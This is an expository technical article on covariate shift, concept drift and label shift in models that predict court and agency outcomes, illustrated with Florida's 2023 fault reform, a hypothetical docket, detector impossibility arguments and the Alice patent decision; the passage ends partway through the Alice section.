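# Concept Drift and Covariate Shift When the Law Itself Changes

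## Facts, rulings and the ways a court's data can change

Covariate shift and concept drift are two ways the cases a predictive model is used on can differ from the cases it was trained on. In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the right answer for each case stays the same. In concept drift, the right answer itself changes, sometimes for cases that look exactly like the old ones. Machine-learning researchers developed the distinction mostly on industrial and commercial data, such as sensor readings and electricity prices. The distinction matters to courts and agencies that use models to decide routine cases because legislatures and higher courts change the right answer on purpose.

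Florida's negligence law is a simple example. Suppose a driver suffers $100,000 of harm in a collision and a jury finds the driver 60 percent to blame. If the driver had sued in 2022, the court would have reduced the award by the driver's share of the fault, to $40,000. A driver who sued in 2024 on identical facts would get nothing, because the law was reformed on March 24, 2023. A plaintiff more than 50 percent at fault can no longer recover damages from any defendant, according to *CS/CS/HB 837*, the Florida Senate's official summary of the reform.

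### Inputs, outcomes and the rule

Write X for the input, meaning whatever the model receives about a case, normally its facts and filings. Write Y for the outcome, such as grant or deny. The rule, P(Y|X), is the probability of each outcome given the input, and it is the form in which the governing law shows up in a court's data. The probability of meeting a particular kind of case with a particular outcome is then a product of two factors:

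P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

In a hypothetical Florida example, 20 percent of plaintiffs are mostly at fault, and 90 percent of plaintiffs recover something under the old law, whatever their share of the blame. The probability that a plaintiff is mostly at fault and recovers is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. After the reform, the first factor is still 0.2, but the second is zero for these plaintiffs, so the product is zero.

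*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, sorts changes in the joint distribution by the part that moves. With one adjustment to the definition of concept drift, the same three categories serve for law:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. A hurricane fills the docket with roof claims, and judges decide each claim as they would have decided it the year before.
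- Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). The Florida plaintiff who is 60 percent to blame used to recover and now does not.
- Label shift is a change in P(Y), the overall share of each outcome, while P(X|Y), the inputs typical of each outcome, stays the same. After a coup abroad an asylum office receives more well-founded claims, but successful files still look like earlier successful files, and failed ones like earlier failures.

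These categories overlap more than the list suggests. In the invented example, the Florida reform lowers the share of plaintiffs who win from 90 to 72 percent. This is not label shift, because the mix of winners also changes. A fifth of them were mostly at fault before the reform, and none are after it. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too. Suppose an asylum file is of a kind equally common among successful and failed claims. If half of all claims succeed, the file has a 50 percent chance of success. If label shift raises the overall success rate to 75 percent, then by Bayes' rule the file's chance also rises to 75 percent, even though asylum law has not changed. A change in P(Y|X) therefore does not by itself prove that the law changed, because something else that the file leaves out may have changed instead.

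How a change in the law appears in the data therefore depends on what X includes. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) uses "hidden context" for circumstances that affect the outcome but are not among the recorded attributes. For a model given only the facts, the statute is hidden context. If the input also included the governing text, a new statute would appear as an unfamiliar input instead of an unexplained change in outcome.

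Researchers' version of X also tends to be cleaner than a court's. Studies often take the facts from published judgments, but Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Craft of Selective Prediction* that courts often finalise their statements of facts only after they know the result. Facts written this way can help a model predict the result, and a model that works from the parties' filings doesn't have them.

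### What different authors mean by "concept drift"

Researchers use "concept drift" to mean several different things. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a widely used review, applies it to any change in P(X, Y), and *CaDrift* (2026) accordingly lists covariate shift as one kind of concept drift. *Diversity of Ensembles for Data Stream Classification* (2019) treats the two terms as synonyms, while *Time to Retrain?* (2024) reserves "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, add that the change must be unforeseeable, which would seem to exclude a repeal whose starting date the government has announced. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that some authors use "drift" only for slow change.

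Here, concept drift means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Requiring P(X) to stay fixed would exclude many changes in law, because people bring different cases once a statute changes.

In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained language classifiers on the facts of Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from 2008–2013 and tested them on decisions from 2022–2026, after Russia's full-scale invasion. The largest drop in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights each type of outcome equally, was from 68.2 to 41.0. Ovcharov calls this temporal concept drift and attributes it to new legislation, evolving judicial practice and the war. But one cannot tell from the drop alone whether the rules changed or the mix of disputes did. The sampling also differed, with equal numbers of granted, dismissed and partly granted claims in the later data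 but not in the earlier data.

One result in the same experiment suggests that reversals played a small part. A smaller model trained on wartime decisions scored 69.3 on the pre-war cases, slightly better than the 67.2 scored by its counterpart trained on pre-war cases. If courts had widely reversed the outcome for the same facts, a model that had learned the new outcomes should have done badly on the old cases. Ovcharov's explanation is that legal language is additive. The related *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) argues that courts still apply pre-war statutes alongside wartime ones, so the law expands. This kind of expansion mostly brings unfamiliar inputs. The Florida reform is harder for a model because the inputs stay familiar.

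### How a detector sends cases to a human

An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags inputs whose score crosses a threshold. A court could run one before its model, so that the model decides the cases that pass and a judge or official handles the flagged ones.

One family of detectors measures distance. The model first converts each filing x into a list of numbers, z(x), arranged so that similar filings lie close together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes a nearest-neighbour version, in which the score is the straight-line distance from the new case to the k-th closest training case:

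d(x) = ‖z(x) − z(x_k)‖

Another version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the new case lies from the average training case for each outcome, adjusting for how widely the training cases spread in each direction. *CORE* (2026) describes such methods as attempts to measure membership in the training distribution.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) discusses a second main family alongside the distance methods, which relies on the model's confidence. The simplest score is the largest probability the model gives any outcome. A case with a 97 percent probability of denial passes, and a case at 52 percent goes to a human. The two families can give different results, since a model may be very confident about a filing unlike any in its training data.

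Staff set the threshold using ordinary cases held back from training. They might choose the distance that 95 percent of those cases fall below, which would send about one ordinary case in twenty to a human in order to catch strange ones. The calculation uses only the new input, the trained model and the stored training cases. It does not use today's ruling on those facts, and the next section shows why the method therefore fails when only the rule has changed.

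Santosh and colleagues used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and let a classifier answer only when its confidence exceeded a threshold. When the threshold is lowered, the classifier answers more cases, but its error rate on them rises. Larger models are more accurate but tend to be overconfident, so a fixed threshold lets through more mistakes than would be expected from their stated probabilities.

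In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works for a legal AI company, tuned a system of this kind on 1,000 cases from the same court. The system was right in 96.8 percent of the cases it cleared without review, and it sent 96.3 percent of its would-be errors to a human. These results are good, but the court found a violation in 89.8 percent of the cases, so always answering "violation" would be right about nine times in ten. The reported rates also imply that the system cleared only about one case in six. Its statistical guarantee depends on exchangeability, which a new rule breaks. Exchangeability means roughly that new cases and the cases used to set the threshold could be swapped without a detectable difference.

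### Forms of legal change

Drift researchers also classify change by how it unfolds over time. As *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms, abrupt drift replaces one pattern with another at a single point. In gradual drift, both patterns coexist during a transition while the new one becomes more common. In incremental drift, which some authors count as a form of gradual drift, one pattern changes continuously, with no clear before and after. In recurring drift, an old pattern returns.

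Amendment and repeal are the nearest legal match for abrupt drift, since a statute has a commencement date. They are also common. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, found that 567 acts, 55 percent of those it counted, amended or repealed existing statutes. This shows that much legislation amends or repeals statutes that models have already learned, though it doesn't refute the additive view of legal language, because an amendment may just insert a new section.

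Overruling a precedent also changes the law abruptly, at least in the court that does it. vLex's *Florida's New Tort Reform Package* recounts how in 1973 the Florida Supreme Court, not the legislature, adopted pure comparative negligence in *Hoffman v. Jones*. Lower courts may take longer to follow a new precedent, particularly where they can argue that it does not cover the case before them.

A new multi-factor test is messier because the data changes abruptly at first and then gradually. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court replaced a near-automatic injunction for winning patent owners with a four-factor test. Such a test takes effect on one day, but nobody knows then how judges will weigh the factors, and outcomes may take years to settle. The *Alice* decision on software patents, discussed in a later section, raised a similar difficulty for patent examiners.

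Administrative guidance can change outcomes without a new statute or judgment. For example, an agency may tell its staff to read a requirement more strictly, and they grant fewer applications the next week. Guidance is a likely source of recurring drift because the agency can withdraw it as easily as issue it. Gradual refinement of case law leaves the least trace of any form of legal change. Over a decade, judges distinguish one precedent, extend another and narrow an exception, causing incremental drift with no single start date.

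Florida's old fault rule has partly recurred. Before 1973, any fault defeated a plaintiff's claim. The driver who is 60 percent to blame would have lost in 1970, recovered in 2000 and lost again in 2024. A driver 40 percent to blame would have lost in 1970 but recovered in both later years.

### Two rules in one docket

A new rule may govern every pending case, only suits filed after a certain date, or only events that happen after it. The 2023 Florida act uses the last two. According to the Florida Senate's summary, it cut the time limit for negligence suits from four years to two, but only for claims that arise after the effective date. Most of the rest, including the fault rule, applies to suits filed after that date. If a driver sues in June 2025 over a collision on March 1, 2023, before the act took effect, the old time limit applies and the suit is on time. But the new fault rule also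 applies, so if the driver was 60 percent to blame, the suit fails.

While older suits remain pending, the court applies both fault rules in the same month. If w is the share of cases with given facts that the old rule still governs, the court's decisions follow a mixture:

P(Y|X) = w × P_old(Y|X) + (1 − w) × P_new(Y|X)

In the invented example, a plaintiff who is mostly at fault recovers with probability 0.9 under the old rule and zero under the new one. When w, the share of these cases decided under the old rule, is 0.7, the recovery rate in the data is 0.63. That rate falls towards zero as the court clears its backlog, so an abrupt change in the statute appears in the data as gradual drift. Medical negligence is a further complication because the legislature exempted it, and the old fault rule still applies.

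Judges may also disagree about which date counts. A litigant's filing on the court-records site Trellis lists 2023 orders in which trial courts applied parts of the act, including the fault rule, to pending suits because they considered the changes procedural. But Kubicki Draper's *Fifth District Holds Florida Tort Reform Limitations on Medical Expenses* reports that in November 2024 an appeal court confined a different section of the act to suits filed on or after March 24, 2023. An earlier Florida law required notice before a suit against an insurer, and it was unclear whether the date of the policy, the claim or the lawsuit determined if the law applied. Insurance Journal's *Florida Appeals Court Says Pre-Suit Notice Requirement Not Retroactive* (2023) describes a court that chose the policy date, in conflict with another recent appeal decision.

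Legislatures can also change the law retroactively. The notes to the fault statute, in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), record a 2011 act that the legislature made retroactive expressly to overrule a 2001 decision of the state's supreme court. In England, by contrast, the old law continued to apply to some cases after its repeal. Landlords lost the power to serve "no fault" eviction notices on May 1, 2026, but Forsters' *Section 21 transitional deadline* (2026) explains that they could still start proceedings on notices served earlier. For notices served in the last three months before the repeal, Shelter's *How section 21 notices will be abolished* gives July 31, 2026 as the final date. The hearing date alone would not show which law governed such a claim, so a model would also need the date of the notice.

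### Reasons behind the outcomes

Law includes reasons as well as results, but P(Y|X) reflects the reasons only through their effect on the results. The Florida driver who is 60 percent to blame lost in 1970 because any fault defeated a claim, and loses now because the driver's share exceeds half. The two rules give different results only for plaintiffs who bear some of the blame but no more than half, so a docket with few such plaintiffs would contain almost no evidence of which rule the court follows.

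A model can likewise match a court's results without following its reasons. Saka compared two frontier language models with a simple word-frequency classifier on a balanced sample of 200 human-rights cases, measuring how likely each was to score a randomly chosen violation case above a randomly chosen case without a violation. The language models reached 0.83 and 0.85, and the word-frequency classifier, which has no understanding of the Convention, reached 0.84.

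## Why a detector that sees only the facts misses a changed rule

If a legislature reverses a rule and the same kinds of cases keep arriving, an out-of-distribution detector will give the same readings as before, however well designed it is. A short proof shows this for any score that depends only on the facts.

### The proof

Let s(x) be the score a detector gives a case with facts x. After training, s is fixed, so identical facts get identical scores however a judge would now rule on them.

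1. Suppose the new law changes P(Y|X) but leaves P(X) alone.
2. For any threshold t, the share of cases scoring above t is the probability that X falls among the inputs for which s(x) > t. This probability depends only on P(X), so the scores have the same distribution before and after the change.
3. The same holds for a batch of cases. If the inputs X₁, …, X_N have the same joint distribution in both periods, so do their scores, and so does any average, maximum or other summary of those scores.
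4. A statistical test gives an alarm when the scores fall in some region that staff chose in advance. The scores are equally likely to fall there in both periods, so

P(alarm | rule changed) = P(alarm | rule unchanged)

The left side is the test's power, the probability that it signals a change when one has occurred. The right side is its false-alarm rate. If a court runs the test once a year and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the test also has a 5 percent chance of signaling a change in the year of a real reversal. A looser threshold raises both probabilities equally.

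In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) proves a more general version for models that rank shares. The power of any such test can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most δ_N, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of a batch of N inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. When δ_N is zero, the equation above follows.

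The condition must hold for the whole batch of claims together. Suppose each claim, taken alone, is as likely as before to have any given facts, but similar claims begin to arrive in clusters. A test that compares many claims could then detect the clustering, though it would still have no information about the rulings.

The proof covers all the usual scores. The distance from a new filing to its nearest training cases is a function of x alone, because the embedding and the stored cases are fixed. A better embedding gives a different function, but it still depends only on x. A fixed model's confidence also depends only on x. If the model gave a filing a 97 percent probability of denial before the reversal, it gives the same filing 97 percent afterwards, even if judges now grant every such application.

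Disagreement within a fixed ensemble (several models trained separately and then frozen) works the same way. Each model's answer depends only on x, so the amount of disagreement does too. All the models learned the old rule, and they still agree about it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists disagreement between models as a possible signal of concept drift, with the caveat that it fails if all the models degrade identically. Disagreement can reveal a reversal that leaves P(X) unchanged only if at least one model has learned from outcomes after the change. If a court retrained one model each month on recent human rulings, that model would start to differ from the others, but the signal would come from the rulings.

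### Experiments with unchanged inputs

Solozobov tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, covering 11 years. The monitors tracked the borrowers' features, the model's scores, its prediction uncertainty and its confidence. Artificial changes to the features moved the readings substantially. When Solozobov changed only the outcomes, the readings did not change at all in any period. The monitors never received the outcomes, so this result is best read as a check that the software behaves as the algebra requires.

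Sanderink ran a similar check on images, combining the error scores of 10,000 pictures into one measure of how well the model was working. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.955 at detecting damage to the pictures, such as blur. When the pictures stayed the same and only their correct labels changed, it scored exactly 0.500. For a portfolio of up to 100 shares, a similar measure scored about 0.55 at identifying days when the ranking model did badly, although the individual scores helped identify which shares the model would misjudge. A detector can therefore help find odd cases but be almost useless for detecting that the model as a whole has gone wrong.

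The benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because it includes one detection algorithm, ABCD, in two versions. One monitors the inputs and the other monitors the classifier's errors. Among 14 detectors, the input version ranked first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly shuffled the input features. When they swapped the label of one class and left the inputs alone, its average rank fell to 13.1, while the error version averaged 3.6.

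The input version also ranked 13.1 when the researchers made one class rarer by dropping some of its cases. Cerqueira and colleagues say both failures occurred because the detector can't observe changes that affect only the label. That is right for the swap, but dropping cases of one class normally changes the mix of inputs too, so the proof doesn't explain that failure. More likely, the detector wasn't sensitive enough to a change it could in principle have detected.

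### A reversal on four percent of the docket

A hypothetical court uses a model to decide 10,000 cases a year. Of these, 400 (4 percent) raise a legal question called issue F. Courts have always granted F cases, and they grant half of the other 9,600. The model is right on 90 percent of F cases and 95 percent of the others, where its mistakes are split evenly between wrong grants and wrong denials. A detector sends the oddest-looking 5 percent of all cases to a human.

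A higher court then reverses the rule on F, so that every F case should now fail. The facts of the cases stay the same. Because there are only two possible outcomes, the model's right answers on F become wrong and its wrong answers become right, so its accuracy on F falls from 90 to 10 percent.

| Per year | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors on other cases | 480 | 480 |
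| Model errors on F cases | 40 | 360 |
| Total error rate | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| Cases the detector flags | 500 | 500 |
| Cases the model would grant | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| Cases that should succeed | 5,200 | 4,800 |

These error rates describe the model's answers before any human review. If F cases look ordinary, the detector flags about 20 of them and lets 380 through. If the flags are also unrelated to the model's mistakes, about 342 of those 380 now get the wrong result, compared with 38 before the rule changed. Overall accuracy is still 91.6 percent, which many people would consider good, but nearly all the new errors affect one group of litigants.

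The detector might already flag F cases more often than other cases, perhaps because the issue is rare. If it flagged half of them before the rule changed, it would still flag half afterward, and human review would prevent half of the new errors. But this protection would be accidental, and the number of flagged cases would not rise.

The court has some evidence of the reversal, because humans decide the 20 flagged F cases under the new rule. They should disagree with the model on about 18 of them, up from about two. The detector uses neither the model's answers nor the human rulings, so staff would notice the change only if they recorded the two side by side and broke down the disagreements by issue.

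### Why the predicted outcomes do not help

The court might try to estimate the true rate of grants from the model's predictions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a method for doing this without new labels. Its example is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. For months the model diagnoses pneumonia in about 0.1 percent of patients, and then one week in January the figure rises to 5 percent. The X-rays have clearly changed, but the true rate of pneumonia may not be 5 percent, because the model makes mistakes.

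The method corrects for those mistakes. From old labelled cases, staff work out how often the model predicts each outcome when the true outcome is known. In the invented court, the model predicts a grant for 94.6 percent of cases that should succeed and 5 percent of cases that should fail. If q is the true share that should succeed, then

predicted grant rate = 0.946 × q + 0.05 × (1 − q)

If the predicted grant rate rose to 60.6 percent, solving for q would give a true rate of about 62 percent. With more than two outcomes, the same calculation uses a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, and involves solving several equations at once.

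The calculation depends on the label-shift assumption that P(X|Y) stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues prove that under this assumption and some milder ones, the true mix of outcomes changes if and only if the mix of predictions changes.

The reversal on F breaks the assumption. F cases used to be among the successes and are now among the failures, so both groups have changed. The model still predicts 5,160 grants, so the method returns the old answer of 52 percent, although the true figure is now 48 percent.

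Lipton and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether label shift is a reasonable assumption. Staff reweight the old cases to match the estimated new mix of outcomes, then test whether the reweighted inputs resemble the new ones. After the reversal, the estimated mix is the same as the old one, so every weight is 1. The old and new inputs match, so the check passes even though the assumption is false.

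They note that their test can sometimes detect concept drift as well. But they also prove that if P(X) is unchanged, the distribution of any fixed model's predictions is unchanged, so the test can detect a new rule only when P(X) has also changed.

### When the facts change as well

The mix of cases on a real docket usually changes over time, and people may file different cases after the law changes, as a later section describes. A detector may then raise an alarm, but it is hard to know what the alarm means.

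Suppose the number of F cases doubles to 800 a year while the total stays at 10,000. A monitor that counts F cases will easily detect the increase. If the rule on F is unchanged, the model makes 540 errors, or 5.4 percent. If a higher court has reversed the rule, the model makes 1,180, or 11.8 percent. The inputs are the same in both situations, so the monitor's readings are too.

Solozobov's loan experiment included one scenario that changed only the borrowers' features and another that made the same changes to the features but also changed the outcomes. Monitors that use only the features and the model's scores cannot distinguish the two scenarios.

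An alarm may also mean little, because with thousands of cases a statistical test can detect differences too small to affect any decision. Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues (2022), who monitored supply-chain models in use and found that all their tests for changed inputs gave highly significant results, but none of these results mattered in practice. A court that treated each such alarm as a possible change in law would send many cases to humans unnecessarily, and staff might learn to ignore the alarms.

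In some fields, people keep the inputs stable on purpose. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses fraudsters who make their transactions resemble legitimate ones while changing the underlying fraud. Something similar could happen in court if lawyers kept drafting claims in the form that used to succeed.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) disputes an earlier classification by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who considered a change in P(Y|X) alone easier to deal with than a change in both P(Y|X) and P(X). Without labels, a change in P(Y|X) alone is harder to deal with because it leaves no trace, while a change in both is visible in P(X) and so at least gives a reason to investigate.

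### Adapting without new rulings

The court might instead skip detection and let the model adapt to the new cases by itself, which researchers call domain adaptation. In its usual form, a learning algorithm receives old cases with outcomes and new cases without them, and must produce a model that works on the new cases.

No algorithm can reliably handle the reversal on F, because it receives exactly the same data whether or not the higher court has reversed the rule. For each F case it must choose grant or deny, and one choice is right under the old rule and the other under the new one. An algorithm that is wrong on 10 percent of F cases under one rule is therefore wrong on 90 percent under the other. Any algorithm gets at least half of the F cases wrong under one rule or the other.

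*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses the same kind of argument to prove the more surprising result that adaptation can fail even when the rule has not changed. In one construction, the old cases lie at odd-numbered points along a line and all have outcome 0, while the new cases lie at even-numbered points. The two sets of inputs are very close by a standard measure. A single rule can also fit both periods whatever the new outcomes are, because no input occurs in both. The new outcomes may all be 0 or all be 1, and the algorithm cannot determine which. For any algorithm, there is a labelling of the new cases on which its error is at least one half, with probability at least one half.

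A legal equivalent would be a training set with only claims for odd numbers of dollars, followed by a docket with only even ones. No court works like this, but the example shows which further assumption would let the algorithm succeed. Ben-David and colleagues note that adaptation does succeed if the old and new inputs are close and a single classifier from the class the algorithm searches has a low error rate in both periods.

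A change in law undermines that second condition. Any classifier that uses only the facts must be wrong about each F case either before or after the reversal, so its error rates for the two periods add up to at least 4 percent. If the reversal affected half the docket, they would add up to at least 50 percent. The filings alone are enough for the court to check whether the two periods' inputs are close, but not whether a good common classifier exists.

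A related bound separates these two parts. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a version for a model that an algorithm learns from old data. For a model that is already fixed, the same reasoning gives

new error ≤ old error + average change in the rule + distance between the old and new inputs

In the invented court, the old error is 5.2 percent. The rule changes completely for 4 percent of cases, so the average change is 4 percent, and the distance between the inputs is zero. The bound is therefore 5.2 + 4 + 0 = 9.2 percent, and the actual new error is 8.4 percent. Unlabelled cases can help estimate the distance between the inputs, but estimating the change in the rule requires rulings.

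Adapting can also make things worse. A common technique, reweighting, gives more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. Ben-David and colleagues describe two problems in which all the new cases come from one small part of the old range. In the first, the rule stays the same, and reweighting brings the error on new cases towards zero, while an unweighted model gets them all wrong. In the second, they flip the new outcomes, so reweighting gets every new case wrong and the unweighted model gets every one right. A court could not tell from the data which method to use, because the old labelled cases and the new inputs are identical in both problems.

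*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the negative result to prediction sets, which list several possible outcomes so as to include the right one with a chosen probability. It proves that old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs place no restriction on the new P(Y|X), so a statistical guarantee for each type of outcome also needs new labels or a further assumption.

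Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which unlabelled cases still provably reduce the number of labelled cases an algorithm needs. But those settings assume a strong relationship between the old and new data, which a legislature has no reason to preserve.

### What label-free methods assume

Researchers continue to publish methods that detect or correct for drift without new labels. Each method avoids the negative results by assuming something about how the data can change. A court would need to know whether a change in law fits that assumption.

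*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) accepts that predicting the new outcomes is not feasible without some assumption about the shift. Label shift is the simplest such assumption. The paper studies a broader one, factorizable joint shift, which includes both label shift and covariate shift. Under this assumption, the probability of each pair of facts and outcome changes by a factor that depends on the facts, multiplied by a factor that depends on the outcome. The odds of a grant must then change by the same multiple for every kind of case. This might describe an agency that becomes stricter in all cases, but it doesn't fit a reversal on one issue, which changes the odds only for F cases.

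Other methods assume that change is slow. Souza and colleagues describe algorithms that follow groups of similar cases as they move gradually through the space of possible inputs. If each group keeps its label as it moves, the algorithm can carry the old labels forward. This suits a sensor whose readings drift with the temperature, but not a statute that takes effect on one day or a doctrine that changes slowly while the facts of the cases stay the same.

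Souza and colleagues also mention methods that assume the data will always return to a pattern seen before. Staff train a model for each known pattern, and the system works out which one currently applies. If an agency keeps issuing and withdrawing a piece of guidance, a court could prepare one model for when it is in force and another for when it is not. But without rulings, the system could choose between them only if the inputs differed between those periods.

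Some methods learn from past episodes of drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for a company that once used labelled data to establish when drift had occurred and now wants to save the expense. The algorithm uses those earlier findings to judge new unlabelled data, so it relies on future drift resembling past drift in its effect on the inputs. Tan and colleagues state that without labels one can detect a change in P(X), or in both P(X) and P(Y|X), but not in P(Y|X) alone.

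Another approach trains a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. Solozobov describes one such method, by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), which aims to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. It could help if, for example, the docket filled up with a type of case that the first model had always handled poorly. But if the second model is fixed, its estimate of the error also depends only on x. In the invented court, it would still estimate an error rate of about 10 percent on F cases after the true rate had risen to 90 percent.

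A more elaborate solution assumes a hidden structure behind the data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines when one can recover a new P(Y|X) without correctly labelled new examples. One of its results needs something like anchor words, which appear only when a particular hidden topic is present. The paper calls this assumption fairly strong. In legal filings, it would require phrases that reliably reveal a case's hidden category, and a known link between the old and new categories.

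Measuring a change in the rule directly requires outcomes from both periods. The estimator in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) compares labelled cases from before and after the change. Sanderink proves that scores alone are not enough, then also uses outcomes. One of the trading monitors checks the model's rankings against early returns, before the full forecast period has ended, and it scored 0.796 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. Sanderink tested it only on historical data for one group of technology-related shares, so the figure is weak evidence about courts. Still, a court that has to wait a year for final judgments might learn something sooner from early outcomes such as rulings on preliminary motions.

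### Hidden context

All these results depend on what X contains. X may leave out relevant circumstances, which Widmer and Kubat call hidden context in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. Their example is the phrase "mild weather", which refers to different temperatures in Siberia and Central Africa. Someone who learned the phrase in one place and moved to the other would find that the same temperature now had a different label. Including the location in the data would remove the contradiction.

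Their practical example is a system that moved work between computers when one of them became overloaded. Whether a computer counted as overloaded depended on the kind of work it was doing, which was the hidden context, but the system had data only on queue lengths. When the kind of work changed, the right decision for the same queue lengths changed too.

Widmer and Kubat designed algorithms that cope with such changes, but these algorithms receive the correct answer after each prediction. Widmer and Kubat point out that even with these answers, no method could keep up if the right answer switched at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every case. Harries et al. (1998), in *Extracting Hidden Context*, look for hidden contexts in previously collected data by grouping stretches in which a single stable rule seems to hold. A court could use this idea to find out whether its archive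 mixes rulings made under two different rules, but it would need the rulings to do so.

In law, the main hidden context is the text in force, meaning the version of the law that governs the particular case. Call it L. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(L = l | X) × P(Y | X, L = l)

where the sum runs over the versions l. When a legislature replaces the old text, P(L|X) moves from the old version to the new one. P(Y|X, L) need not change at all. Florida's old and new fault rules, for example, each give the same answer to the same facts in any year. The reform changed only which of them governs. If the input consists of X alone, the reform is concept drift. If the input consists of X and L together, the same reform is covariate shift, which a detector can register.

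Hinder and colleagues define P(Y|X) as unchanged if, once X is known, the date provides no further information about Y. In the invented court, the date is informative because an F case succeeds in one year and fails in the next. Once the input includes the text in force, the date adds no information, provided that the text accounts for everything that changed.

Adding the text in force to the input is more useful than adding the date, because the text stays the same until someone amends it. Every new case has a date later than any in the training data, so a detector that relied on dates would flag every case whether or not the law had changed.

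The number of cases flagged also depends on which text staff attach. If they attach the whole code to every case, one amendment makes all 10,000 cases look unfamiliar. If they attach only the provisions that each case depends on, and the detector recognises the new version, it flags about 880 cases: the 400 F cases and about 480 others. This requires a person or system to identify correctly which provisions apply and, for a case that began before the amendment, which version governs.

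An ordinary distance score may still miss the amendment, because a legislature can reverse an outcome by adding the word "not" to a long section, and the section's embedding may hardly change. Comparing version numbers would be more reliable and needs no machine learning, but it would also flag amendments that only renumber a section or modernise its wording without changing the outcome.

Adding the text of the law is also not enough for the model to learn how to decide cases under a new version. If every training case carried the same version, the model could not learn how outcomes depend on the text. The training data are compatible with any outcome under the new version, so the argument about the two possible rules applies again. A language model that can read the new provision may do better, and a later section covers tests of models given statute text.

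Some changes, such as the retirement of judges or the gradual refinement of case law, come with no text that could be added to a model's input. They remain hidden context even for a model given every statute, and they show up only in the rulings.

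## Patent applications judged before and after the Alice decision

The US Supreme Court's June 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* changed the outcome of many patent applications, although the statute stayed the same. A large number of applications were waiting at the patent office at the time. Applicants had drafted them with the old law in mind, but examiners now judged them under the new one. Researchers can therefore compare similar applications under two rules, which is rarely possible with real legal data.

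### What Alice changed

To get a US patent, an invention must be new (Section 102 of the patent statute) and not obvious (Section 103), and the application must describe it clearly and fully (Section 112). Section 101 sets a separate requirement, called eligibility: the invention must be the kind of thing that can be patented at all. Its wording is broad, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Patent-Eligible Subject Matter Reform in the 116th Congress* (2019), the Supreme Court has long read it to exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, though the statutory text does not require these exceptions.

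Alice Corporation owned four patents on a computerised way of settling financial obligations through an intermediary. Whalen and Zingg, in *Innovating under Uncertainty*, describe the two-step test that the court applied to them, which builds on its 2012 decision in *Mayo v. Prometheus*. The court first decides whether a claim, the part of an application that defines the invention, is directed to something in an excluded category, such as an abstract idea. If it is, the court then looks for an "inventive concept", something in the claim that adds significantly more than the idea itself. The court found that Alice's claims amounted to an instruction to carry out intermediated settlement on an ordinary computer, so they failed the test.

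The text of Section 101 was the same before and after this decision, so a model that received it with every application could not have detected the change from that text alone. Its input would also have had to include the case law or the instructions that the patent office later gave its examiners.

### Applications filed under the old law

*Adjusting to Alice* (2020), by the patent office economists Toole and Pairolero, measured how examiners responded to Alice. It looked only at the first office action, the examiner's first formal decision on an application. This is the best record of what the examiner alone thought, because later stages involve attorneys, supervisors and negotiation. The study also included only applications filed before Alice, because later applicants could word their claims to suit the new test, as a later section describes.

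The main analysis covers 1,027,924 applications that received a first action between 2013 and 2016. Toole and Pairolero identified the technologies that Alice affected by using court cases in which patents were challenged as abstract ideas. These cases involved 33 technology classes, which contain about a third of the applications. The comparison group consists of 382 classes that did not appear in any of the eligibility cases the office tracks.

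They also computed a score for how abstract the language of each application's claims was. The averages were as follows.

| | Before Alice | After Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractness, affected technologies | 0.02416 | 0.02419 |
| Abstractness, other technologies | 0.01682 | 0.01676 |
| First actions with an eligibility rejection, affected | 21.11% | 28.34% |
| First actions with an eligibility rejection, other | 5.42% | 6.18% |
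| Variance between examiners, affected | 0.091 | 0.123 |
| Variance between examiners, other | 0.027 | 0.030 |

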